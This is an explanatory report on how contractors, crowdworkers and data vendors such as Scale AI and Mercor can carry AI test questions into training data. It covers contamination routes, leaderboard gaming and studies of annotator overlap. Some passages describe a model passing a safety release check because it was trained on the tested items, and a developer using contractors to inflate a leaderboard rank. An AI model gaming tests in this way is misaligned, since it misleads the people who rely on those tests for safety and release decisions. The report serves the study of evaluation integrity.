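# How annotators, contractors and crowdworkers carry AI test questions into training data

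## How test questions can reach training data through people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on material that people write and grade by hand, some for training and some for testing. Developers try to keep the two sets apart, because a test measures a model's ability only if the model was not trained on the questions. But the same companies, and sometimes the same people, produce both. A worker can therefore carry a question from a test into training data through memory, notes or a chatbot window, even if the two projects never share a file.

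### Training, testing and contamination

During pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of which comes from the web. *Post-training* comes later and uses more carefully chosen material: example answers, human ratings of one answer against another, and graded tasks that shift the model towards whatever scores well (reinforcement learning). Each prompt, answer, rating or graded task in that material is a *training item*. Paid outsiders supply some of these items. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources for its Claude 4 models, in a passage that Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces.

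An *evaluation item* is a prompt for testing a model, plus a reference answer or a rubric (the criteria a grader applies). A benchmark is a published collection of these items. In a *holdout set*, the test's owner withholds the items or their answers from the model's developer. Some tests are *release gates*, which a model update must pass before the developer releases it. Developers can also use tests to set the conditions of a release. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company relied on its assessments when it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

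*Contamination* is the presence of evaluation content in training data, so that the test no longer measures performance on unseen items. A contaminated mathematics score overstates a model's skill at mathematics. Contamination of a safety test can be more dangerous, because a model may refuse the tested request only because it was trained on it. The model could then pass the safety check required for release and still help with a close variant that nobody tested.

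### From developer to worker and back

A developer that needs several thousand prompts from lawyers or nurses can hire a *labeling vendor*, a company such as Scale AI or Mercor that recruits and manages people for the work. The vendor turns the developer's request into written instructions with sample items. Workers write prompts to those instructions, reviewers correct or reject them, and the vendor delivers what remains. Some of the prompts later go back to workers, who rate the answers that the developer's model gives. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes some people who write prompts and others who evaluate the outputs of prompts that someone else wrote. A *contractor* works on assigned projects, often as a paid expert, whereas a *crowdworker* takes small tasks from an open online platform.

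One worker's account suggests how similar test questions and training tasks can look to the people who write them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the experience of a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, on a Mercor project. Several hundred people were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal, which took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model it was or what the project was for. A question with an ideal answer and a list of criteria has all the parts of both an evaluation item and a graded training task. Mercor halted the project two days after Katya started, then offered Katya a different job judging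 chatbots' conversations with real users on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions.

Even the buyer may not specify whether material is for testing or training. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes a posting in which Mercor sought someone who could authorise access to a startup's codebase for AI evaluations, "or potentially AI model training". ConductAtlas, a database of companies' policy clauses, reproduces a passage from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's training and tests. In it, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for people on outside data platforms. Preference selection, in which a worker picks the better of two answers, typically supplies training data, while safety evaluation is testing. Anthropic's suppliers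 therefore do both kinds of work, though this alone does not show that the same people do both.

So many people do this work that tracking them individually is hard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that outside vendors vetted them. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The platforms were also used for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Red-team prompts are unusually easy to reuse, because a prompt that makes a model fail is useful both as a later test and as training data.

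### Several vendors, unknown clients

Workers have a financial reason to sign up with more than one vendor. According to SOMO, a Dutch research centre on multinational companies, platforms typically hire them as independent contractors and pay by the task, and only if the client approves the work. Much of the time spent waiting for tasks is unpaid. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 66% reported waiting at their computers for tasks at least three hours a week, 26% reported more than eight, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. The union has a stake in these findings, and its respondents, with a median wage of $15 an hour, earned far less than the experts Mercor recruits. But expert work can also run short. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications specialist who had been billing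 twenty hours a week on a leading laboratory's project. After the client cut the time allowed per task and the workforce tripled, she billed three hours over her last two weeks.

*I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay, describes working for Mercor, Outlier, Turing, Handshake and Micro1, among others, under a platform name that changes with the payer. The assignments range from rating a chatbot's tone to writing red-team prompts. Such accounts show that some people work for several vendors and why they do it, but not how common this is.

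*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that, because of trade secrecy, employers hand out assignments without naming the client, the application or the purpose of the data, and warn workers not to discuss them. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* adds that projects commonly go by nicknames and that workers often must sign a nondisclosure agreement. This secrecy keeps a test away from outsiders, but it also prevents workers from noticing a conflict. Someone who wrote test prompts in March under one nickname can't tell that a project in May, under another nickname and through another vendor, trains the model that will take the test.

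### Three routes

In an invented example, Ana, a contractor with legal training, writes a prompt for a privacy test that a developer's models must pass before release. In the prompt, a landlord suspects that a tenant is running a business from the flat and asks how to read the messages on her phone without her noticing. Under Ana's rubric, the model must decline and should mention the lawful remedies for a breach of lease, and it loses a point if it accuses the user of bad intentions.

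*A shared vendor.* The developer, or a competitor, now orders training prompts about privacy from the vendor that employed Ana. The vendor has one pool of people with legal training, so it assigns many of the same people again. A project manager, short of time, adapts the old instructions and leaves in the landlord prompt as an example of an unlawful request with a believable motive. Forty writers, none of whom knows the example came from a test, read it and write prompts about landlords, employers and suspicious parents.

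*Reuse by an annotator.* Ana keeps a file of prompts that passed review. When a second vendor asks for training prompts about surveillance in the home, pasting in an old one saves her an hour, and a prompt that one reviewer accepted will probably satisfy another. She may also reuse a prompt without realizing it. Months later, she remembers a good scenario but not where it came from, and writes it again with a woman and her lodger in place of the landlord. The test would be just as contaminated if Ana had first sold the prompt as training material and then offered it for the test.

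*Drafting with a language model.* Bruno has never seen Ana's prompt. He asks a chatbot for ten requests in which a user gives a plausible reason for invading someone's privacy, and submits the best of them. The chatbot can pass on Ana's landlord prompt only if it has already been exposed to it, perhaps because the test is public or because another worker pasted the prompt into a chat that the provider later trained on. Even without that exposure, the two submissions can resemble each other if Ana drafted hers with the same chatbot, because one model tends to produce the same stock scenarios. Some workers do use AI help. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique the AI they were supposed to assess.

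A training item can inflate a test score only if it reaches a developer whose model is evaluated on that test. A company's private test is affected only if the item enters that company's own training data, while a benchmark used by the whole industry is exposed to every vendor and every client.

### What can leak

The most obvious leak is the exact item, which lets a model learn the right response to one string of words. A reworded item, such as the lodger version, is a *semantic duplicate*, meaning the same question in different words. Filters that search for matching text remove exact copies far more reliably than semantic duplicates. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that after exact duplicates are removed, a training set may still contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions and samples distilled from other models, any of which can point towards the correct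 answer.

Rubrics and reference answers can leak without the prompt. A model might never see the prompt about Ana's landlord, yet learn from a reused rubric that graders reward a mention of lawful remedies and penalize accusations. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this possibility, *guideline contamination*, where the model sees the instructions that annotators followed, from exposure to the raw text behind a test and from exposure to its labels. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) extends guideline contamination to the instructions that evaluators receive about what to cover and how.

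Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, may be a recent case. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. These ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model might have produced them without having seen the test. The results across tasks are harder to explain that way. Under the same prompting, an automatic judge found at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. How the rules might have reached the model, through people or otherwise, is not known.

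*Annotator overlap* occurs when the same people write or judge both the training data and the test, whether or not anyone copies anything. It is the least tangible kind of leak, because it can consist only of an author's tastes and habits. Suppose an annotator named Ana likes property disputes, writes in the first person, and penalizes lecturing more than other graders do. A model trained on hundreds of her items learns to satisfy her, and will do well on a test she also wrote even if the two sets share no items.

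Researchers disagree about whether overlap without copying should count against a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reserves "benchleaking" for test examples that enter training, and uses "benchmaxxing" when a developer optimises towards a test without them, for instance by synthesising similar examples. Ana's habits are closer to benchmaxxing, though nobody need have intended to optimise towards the test. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) also count a "distributional" type, in which the items are new but their pattern is so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning. To decide such cases, they propose that the evaluator choose, before scoring, a set of changes that should not matter, such as new names or altered numbers, and then report scores on both the original and the changed items. For example, a model that refuses the landlord but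 helps an employer with the same request has learned something narrower than respect for privacy.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training data can help a model on a test merely by resembling it. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli and colleagues (2024) found that for GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, training data from the same domain as the test often helped as much as the test data itself. Their experiments concerned pre-training, so they don't show whether one author's style has a comparable effect in post-training.

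### The place of human routes in contamination surveys

Palavalli and colleagues classify contamination by whether all or only part of the test set entered the training data, whether other text was mixed with it, and whether the examples lost their answers, were reworded or gained extra context. Ana's lodger prompt would fit as an altered example, but the scheme has no category for the annotator or vendor who carried the test data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) condenses the scheme into contamination of a dataset, for instance through leaked or mixed-in test data, and contamination of single examples, for instance through masking or rewriting. Neither category depends on who wrote or handled the examples. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* does include people, but as users who type benchmark questions into a deployed model,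 which may then be trained further on what they typed.

Other papers focus mostly on material from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common mechanisms: scraped benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the problems, fine-tuning sets with benchmark-like questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. The fine-tuning sets may well include vendor work, but the paper's list does not identify who wrote them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) likewise attributes leaks of access-controlled benchmarks to data aggregation, distillation and continued pre-training.

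The scheme of Angulo and colleagues comes closest to covering leaks through people, because it sorts leaks by the defence each one defeats. They say a private test set stops only direct leaks of items, and only while the set stays isolated. They have web crawls in mind, but isolation matters more for human routes, because the people who write a private test have seen it, and a contractor's notes may still contain questions from a holdout set that no crawler can reach.

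Researchers neglect human routes partly because they can inspect only some training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) checked six multiple-choice benchmarks with search engines and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found contamination of 1% to 47%. It also notes that the method may miss leaks in crowdsourced or non-public training data, which is where vendors' work ends up. Leaks during post-training are also hard to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors were close to random guessing on items that entered during reinforcement learning, though its own method, Self-Critique, did considerably better. The brief coverage of human routes in surveys is therefore weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

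Company disclosures can leave the route just as unclear. Anthropic had Claude review its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, Claude criticised the report's reassuring tone because a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair. The Next Web's account does not link those leaks to contractors or any other specific source.

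## Company records and press reports on vendors that supply both tests and training data

Scale AI and Mercor both openly sell training data to AI developers and rank the models that those developers release. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* advertises benchmarks and training datasets from a single marketplace of experts, and lists the top five AI laboratories among the company's users. Readers of Mercor's *APEX newsletter* who want to "evaluate models or source training data" can hire the team behind its benchmarks for either job. It is much harder to find out whether the same individuals do both kinds of work, and the safeguards that the two companies describe mostly address other ways that test questions could enter training data.

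### Scale AI's private leaderboards

Scale AI launched its SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, in May 2024. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, the first four boards ranked 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI on writing code, following detailed instructions, handling Spanish and solving fifth-grade mathematics problems. Scale said in its launch announcement, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), that experts wrote the prompts from scratch and that it would never publish them. It used interviews and trial tasks with known answers to vet the people who judged the models' answers.

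When Scale tests a closed model, it sends each prompt to the developer's servers through an API, the interface that lets outside programs use the model. The developer therefore receives even questions that have been kept off the web, and could log them, have someone write good answers and train its next model on both. To address this, SEAL's eligibility rule by default admits a developer's models to a board only the first time Scale runs that board's prompts on any of them. A successor released six months later would have to wait for new prompts, which Scale planned to add several times a year. Scale allows exceptions, such as a major launch where it considers the risk of overfitting low, but it greys out the model's entry and notes the risk.

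Under the rule in the announcement, a developer counts as exposed to a leaderboard's prompts only if Scale has already run them on one of that developer's models. Suppose Ana, the contractor with legal training, writes ten prompts for a SEAL leaderboard and then writes training prompts on similar themes for one of Scale's clients. The client's first model to take the test may have trained on a reworded SEAL question, but it would still be eligible because Scale had never run the leaderboard on that client's models.

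Scale AI's rankings page, *Leaderboards*, has a shorter rule, under which a model can appear only the first time "an organization encounters the prompts". Scale kept this wording on a later version of the page, by which time the boards mixed private and open-source datasets. Read broadly, this rule would also exclude a developer that had met the prompts in a delivery of training data. To enforce that reading, Scale would have to compare its deliveries with its tests, but it doesn't describe such a comparison on either version of the page. It also doesn't say, on either version or in the announcement, whether people who write or judge SEAL items may also work on training projects. The announcement refers readers to notes beside each board for details of how Scale made the datasets.

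Scale also promised to work with outside organisations on a review of its methods. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, still describe that review as planned. They recommend keeping a benchmark's content, such as its questions and answer keys, private and making its design public, meaning what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. They cite the SAT, the American college admissions test, as a model. They rate SEAL high for keeping its content private, low to moderate for openness about its design, and moderate for trust.

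One of Truong and colleagues' reasons for doubt is that Scale supplies both tests and training data. The tasks that Scale sells to clients may resemble the tasks in its tests, and annotators who work on both may carry preferences from one to the other. They take this argument from *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, by Bansal and Maini (2025), and do not measure overlap in Scale's data. Their comparison with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is more useful. The institute also hides its face recognition test data, but it has no commercial stake in which company wins.

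### Votes from Outlier contributors

SEAL Showdown, which Scale launched in September 2025, has no fixed questions. Gu (2025) explains in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that the votes come from contributors on Outlier, the platform Scale uses to hire people for data work. They get free access to leading models in an app called Playground and use it for their own purposes. The app occasionally shows them two anonymous answers to the same message and asks which they prefer. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Gu, a product manager at Scale, described participation as voluntary and unpaid.

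Showdown therefore draws its judges from a workforce that Scale also hires to produce data. A contributor could score answers by a client's instructions and later vote in Showdown with the same standards in mind, which would give an advantage to a model trained on those scores. No small group of professional raters dominates the vote, however. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about 60% of voters had made three comparisons or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of the total. So one person's quirks matter little, but a habit that a large training project has taught to thousands of contributors could still affect the results.

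The rankings have no fixed questions to leak, but the votes behind them need protection. Scale promises never to give those votes to outside parties. It also withholds data from a "substantially similar distribution" for 60 days after collection but may then sell it. Scale doesn't define "substantially similar", so it is unclear whether the rule would cover a custom project in which a client pays Outlier contributors to rate ordinary conversations.

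Questions about the news can go stale within sixty days, but voters' preferences change more slowly. In the report's data, an answer that was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons, while one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. A developer could learn that preference from old votes as easily as from new ones. Scale corrects its rankings for length, formatting and loading time, which removes much of the reward for learning those preferences, but it doesn't correct for others, such as a preference for a friendly tone.

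### The xAI leaderboard project

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI was using contractors hired through Scale to raise the rank of its model Grok on WebDev Arena. On that leaderboard, which has since become part of a larger one, users ask for a website and vote for the better of two anonymous models' attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*.

This differs from leaking a test, because each WebDev Arena voter brought a new request and there was no stored list of questions for a contractor to copy. Contractors could, however, give Grok practice on the sort of website voters ask for and teach it what voters like. If Grok had trained on a voter's exact request for a bakery home page, its success on that request would not show how well it could build a page for a florist. Training on hundreds of home pages for small businesses, though, might well make it better at building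 them, including the florist's. The higher rank would then mislead only someone who took it as evidence of programming skill in general, or who assumed that rival models had received no such practice.

Bansal and Maini point out that developers have fine-tuned models on conversations released by the operator of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for general chat, and name Google's Gemma as an example. Users of such leaderboards often ask the same things, so some of the released requests probably come up again in slightly different words.

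While Scale supplied the labour for a project to raise a client's rank on another organisation's leaderboard, it also ran its own leaderboards, which it promoted as impossible to game. Neither the first-encounter rule nor the 60-day delay would prevent a similar project aimed at a Scale leaderboard if the contractors worked only from a general idea of what that leaderboard rewards.

### Mercor's benchmarks and training sets

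Mercor calls its benchmarks APEX. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a closed set of 200 tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and primary care medicine. Each task has a rubric with an average of 29 criteria. Mercor recruited 76 professionals through its own platform to write them, and gave priority to people with data labeling experience. Since much labeling work is used for training, it is likely that some of the same people worked on both test and training data. The paper's account of recruitment doesn't cover where the experts got this experience, or whether they could take training projects afterwards.

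Material similar to the test questions also exists outside the test. Contributors started 300 prompts and reviewers approved 200, but the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 100. It prints part of a law task about a dead musician's copyrights, which the same group of experts wrote at the same time but Mercor left out of the test. A developer that trained on such material would learn a good deal about how these experts write and grade test questions, even without seeing any of the questions themselves.

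As a closed test is used, people and models other than its authors see it. Mercor graded the answers with a panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the criteria passed through models made by three of the developers it was ranking. Mercor also reused its held-out prompts in *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which matches 29 benchmarks to the tasks of American occupations. A language model sorted the prompts, and human experts checked its work on the APEX benchmarks. Mercor had good reasons for both uses.

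Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) released all 480 tasks of the second benchmark, *APEX-Agents*, with their rubrics, reference outputs and files. Each task requires an AI agent to use the documents, spreadsheets and mail of a simulated company to produce work such as a legal memorandum. On its page *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor offers the entire dataset as open source but claims further down that the full set stays private so that models can't train on it. Anyone can in fact download the 480 tasks, so they could enter training data without a contractor leaking them.

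Mercor sells training data alongside this benchmark. The catalogue in its *Off-the-shelf data* includes 2,620 tasks under the name APEX Agents, which clients can license for training. According to the benchmark's page, "the same expert network" builds the company's licensed datasets. Other training sets in the catalogue carry the names of tests that other organisations created, including BrowseComp, GDPval and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam). Mercor presents some of these sets as expansions of the originals or successors to them, which suggests that the tasks are new but similar in style. Mercor doesn't explain in the catalogue how it checks these sets against the original tests.

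Mercor has measured how much such training helps on its own benchmark. In *Expert data drives model performance* (2026), Foody, Vidgen and Robinson report training GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, on 874 tasks. The model completed 3.8% of the benchmark's tasks at the first attempt before training, and afterwards its rate had nearly doubled overall and tripled in corporate law. In February, Mercor (2026) reported that training on about 2,000 tasks had put an open model at the top of its corporate law ranking. In a third experiment, described in Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), training on 1,928 tasks from the catalogue raised the score of a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 16.11% to 27.29%.

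None of the prompts or simulated companies in that last training set appear in the benchmark, and Mercor concludes that "there is no contamination". That is correct if contamination means copied items, but the training tasks had the same format as the test, covered the same three professions, and were written by people from the same network. Angulo and colleagues would call this "distributional" contamination. The model may have improved at legal and financial work, or it may have learned what Mercor's experts tend to include in rubrics.

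Mercor's further tests suggest that at least some of the gain was general skill. Most of the gain remained when the company changed the software through which the model used its tools. Scores also rose on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test from outside Mercor, while results on HLE and GPQA, two tests of difficult questions, stayed the same within the margin of error. Giving the trained model legal and banking tasks written by people with no connection to Mercor would be a more direct check. A gain much smaller than 11 points on those tasks would mean that part of the original improvement was specific to tasks written by Mercor's authors.

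The same uncertainty affects the public ranking. In January 2026 the best model completed 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 84.2%, but on a different version of the test. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that Mercor cut the set to 80 tasks in each profession and had its own experts audit them three times, and that clearer tasks raised scores overall. Models also improved greatly during the year at all kinds of work. Some of the rise may still come from training on tasks like those in Mercor's catalogue, but Mercor doesn't list what the leading laboratories have bought, so outsiders can't estimate how much.

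### The argument over conflicts of interest

Bansal and Maini argue against vendors ranking their own clients. A company that sells a developer training data has a reason to choose test questions that favor the developer's model, because a good ranking makes the data look good. Annotator overlap alone could bias the rankings even if the vendor is honest, an effect that Bansal and Maini simulated with language models in place of annotators. They propose that evaluators publish their financial ties to developers, and they point to the "Chinese walls" that financial firms must keep between divisions with conflicting interests.

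They also acknowledge that they saw no such effect in the SEAL rankings of the time. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) reports that models from OpenAI, a customer of Scale, led three of the first four boards, and that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led the fourth. Favouritism could produce that result, but so could OpenAI having the strongest models. A vendor that supplies all the large laboratories has little to gain by favouring one of them. The developers most at risk of being disadvantaged are those that buy no data from the vendor, such as a university group whose model was never trained on its annotators' work.

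Scale AI announced in March 2026 that a new research group, Scale Labs, would build on SEAL's work and study both evaluation and post-training methods. The company also gives prizes to the models it ranks. *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025) presents the first set, which was based entirely on Scale's own leaderboards, to which the company had added 15 benchmarks that year. Scale has thus moved away from the separation that Bansal and Maini recommend, though none of this is improper, and researchers who know how models learn may well write better tests.

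The vendors' best defence is that few others could do the work. Each task in the first APEX benchmark would take an expert 3.5 hours on average, and the task writers included former employees of Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. A university group that wanted such people would probably have to hire them through a vendor. Vendors can also replace questions as old ones become less useful. In Scale's launch announcement, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, supported private evaluations, arguing that developers have an incentive to game public ones.

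Developers need clean internal tests because they use the results for their own decisions. A laboratory that has bought legal training data wants to know whether its model has improved at law, and a contaminated test would hide a bad purchase. Public leaderboards create a different incentive because, as Truong and colleagues note, a top place brings attention and investment. A developer can profit from an inflated rank as long as outsiders believe it, and so can the vendor that sold the data.

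### The Mercor breach, the lawsuits and the search for a documented leak

A security breach at a vendor that works for several developers can also expose all of their secrets at once. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported in April that Mercor had confirmed a breach that began with an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to hold four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and video interviews with experts. The asking price was allegedly $1 million, and the seller could sell the same data to several buyers.

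Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The damage to Mercor's business seems to have been limited, since by July the company was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the previous figure (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026).

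A theft on this scale could let any developer buy private test questions and their rubrics, but it is not known whether it did. Kannegieter writes that it is unclear how much annotated data the hackers obtained, as opposed to personal information about the experts. The sample described in Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* included references to Slack messages and videos of workers talking with Mercor's AI systems, but no test items.

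The breach also led to at least seven class actions by late April. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. They also allege that it trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. If the allegation about training is true, one organisation's material can enter another's training data through a vendor, though the complaint as reported concerns ownership, not test questions. Mercor said that it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits and complies with all relevant laws.

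In an earlier dispute, Scale alleged that a former executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Mercor responded that it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. The documents allegedly included strategies for a large customer, and Axios mentions no evaluation items among them.

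These records contain no case of a test question reaching a model's training data through a vendor. Anthropic acknowledged leaks in August 2026, but their route is not public. To document a leak through a vendor, someone would need access to both the test and the client's training data, and usually to the names of the people who wrote each. Vendors and developers are the most likely to have that access, but to publish what they found, they would have to admit their own failure.

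## Studies of annotators who work on both training and test sets

A model can score higher when the same annotators write its training and test questions, even if nobody copies a question. The clearest measurements of this effect come from older crowdsourced datasets, which relied on a few prolific workers to write both sets of questions.

### Models that learn who wrote the question

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets that record who wrote each example. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. In CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. In MNLI, 380 people wrote 402,517 examples. They read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and a model has to predict which.

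The researchers trained BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on each dataset. They first added a code identifying the writer to every example, which shouldn't help if writers' habits don't matter. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, it reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 means no misses and no false identifications. On MNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

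The researchers then tested BERT on writers whose work was not in its training data. For each dataset, they chose five groups of five people who had contributed few examples. For each group, they trained the model on everyone else's examples and tested it on the group's examples. They compared the result with a random split of the same size, in which one person's examples can appear in both the training and test sets.

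| Dataset | Change in accuracy for each group of unseen writers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −14.7, −19.4, −12.4, −13.7, −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5, +6.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8 |
| MNLI | +2.5, −1.1, −4.6, −1.5, +0.5 |

Only OpenBookQA has a consistent pattern, with an average loss of 16.7 points. Its test groups had only about 44 to 131 questions each, so the individual figures are rough. The CommonsenseQA results varied so much between repeated runs that little can be concluded from them. The MNLI results were more stable, but they include both gains and losses, as they would if some people write harder examples than others.

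To separate the effect of a writer's habits from the difficulty of their questions, Geva and colleagues held out the examples of each of the five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set. If the questions were just hard, adding a few to the training set shouldn't help much. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI. Some of the gain may come from subject matter rather than style, because OpenBookQA's workers wrote each question from a given scientific fact, and the model might have learned about magnets from someone who wrote several questions about them. In either case, a random split would have overstated how well the model handles questions from new people.

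Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because it was large and its examples were spread more evenly across writers. Some recent datasets spread the work much further. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. A data labeling platform supplied its 3,603 annotators, who came from five countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so nobody contributed more than about 0.5% of the conversations. Expert projects can't easily recruit that many people. Mercor's first APEX benchmark, for example, had 76 authors.

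Having the same people in the training and test sets may sometimes matter very little. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports an F1 score of 89.34% for a system that looks for signs of anxiety in posts by people absent from its training data. The score was about 0.7 points higher when the same people could appear in both sets. But these people wrote ordinary posts, whereas OpenBookQA's workers invented questions and wrong answers, which gave them more opportunity to leave a recognisable pattern.

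Overlap can also be intentional. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) includes every annotator in the training data because the models it studies predict how particular people will rate a text. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) uses one split to test models on new texts and another to test them on new annotators. A chatbot's developer usually wants to know how well the model will work for people who didn't contribute to its training data, so the test needs new annotators. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a test similar to MNLI, therefore includes questions from workers whose writing appears only in the test set.

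### Writers who imitate the same examples

Different people can develop the same habits if they read the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues looked for the most common wording in the sample questions from the instructions for 14 language-understanding datasets. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's samples shared one pattern, which appeared in 60.5% of the questions that crowdworkers wrote. For Quoref, a reading test, 36% of the samples asked for a name in words such as "What is the name", as did 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions that crowdworkers wrote.

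To check whether people would have chosen those words anyway, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without samples in the instructions. The Quoref pattern made up 32% of questions with samples and 8% without. For questions about how long an event lasts, "how long" made up 68% with samples and 38% without. So "how long" is partly natural English, but the samples made it much more common. Ten students is a small group, though the differences are large.

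The effect on scores was smaller than the effect on wording. With the full training sets, the smaller T5 model averaged 56.4 on test questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. The larger one averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Parmar and colleagues conclude that large models are generally less sensitive to such patterns, but the gap for another model, BART, was about five points in both sizes. All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how much the patterns would affect a current model.

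The gaps were larger when the researchers trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. In DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, most questions ask "how many". A model trained only on those scored 75.7 on "how many" test questions and 31.8 on the others. When trained on the full dataset, it scored 76 on the "how many" questions and 78.9 on the others. The other questions were therefore not harder, and the model had scored low on them because its training had left them out.

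This means a vendor can't remove a training project's resemblance to a test by assigning new people if they receive the old instructions. In the invented example, forty writers imitated Ana's landlord prompt after seeing it as a sample, and Parmar and colleagues' results make that plausible.

### Contractors who trained a model and then judged it

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs for training. The contractors also carried out the main evaluations, a kind of overlap that vendors now rarely describe.

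To test whether InstructGPT had only learned these contractors' preferences, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, who produced no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and used data from four groups at a time to train reward models, which predict the answer a person will prefer. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the four training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%.

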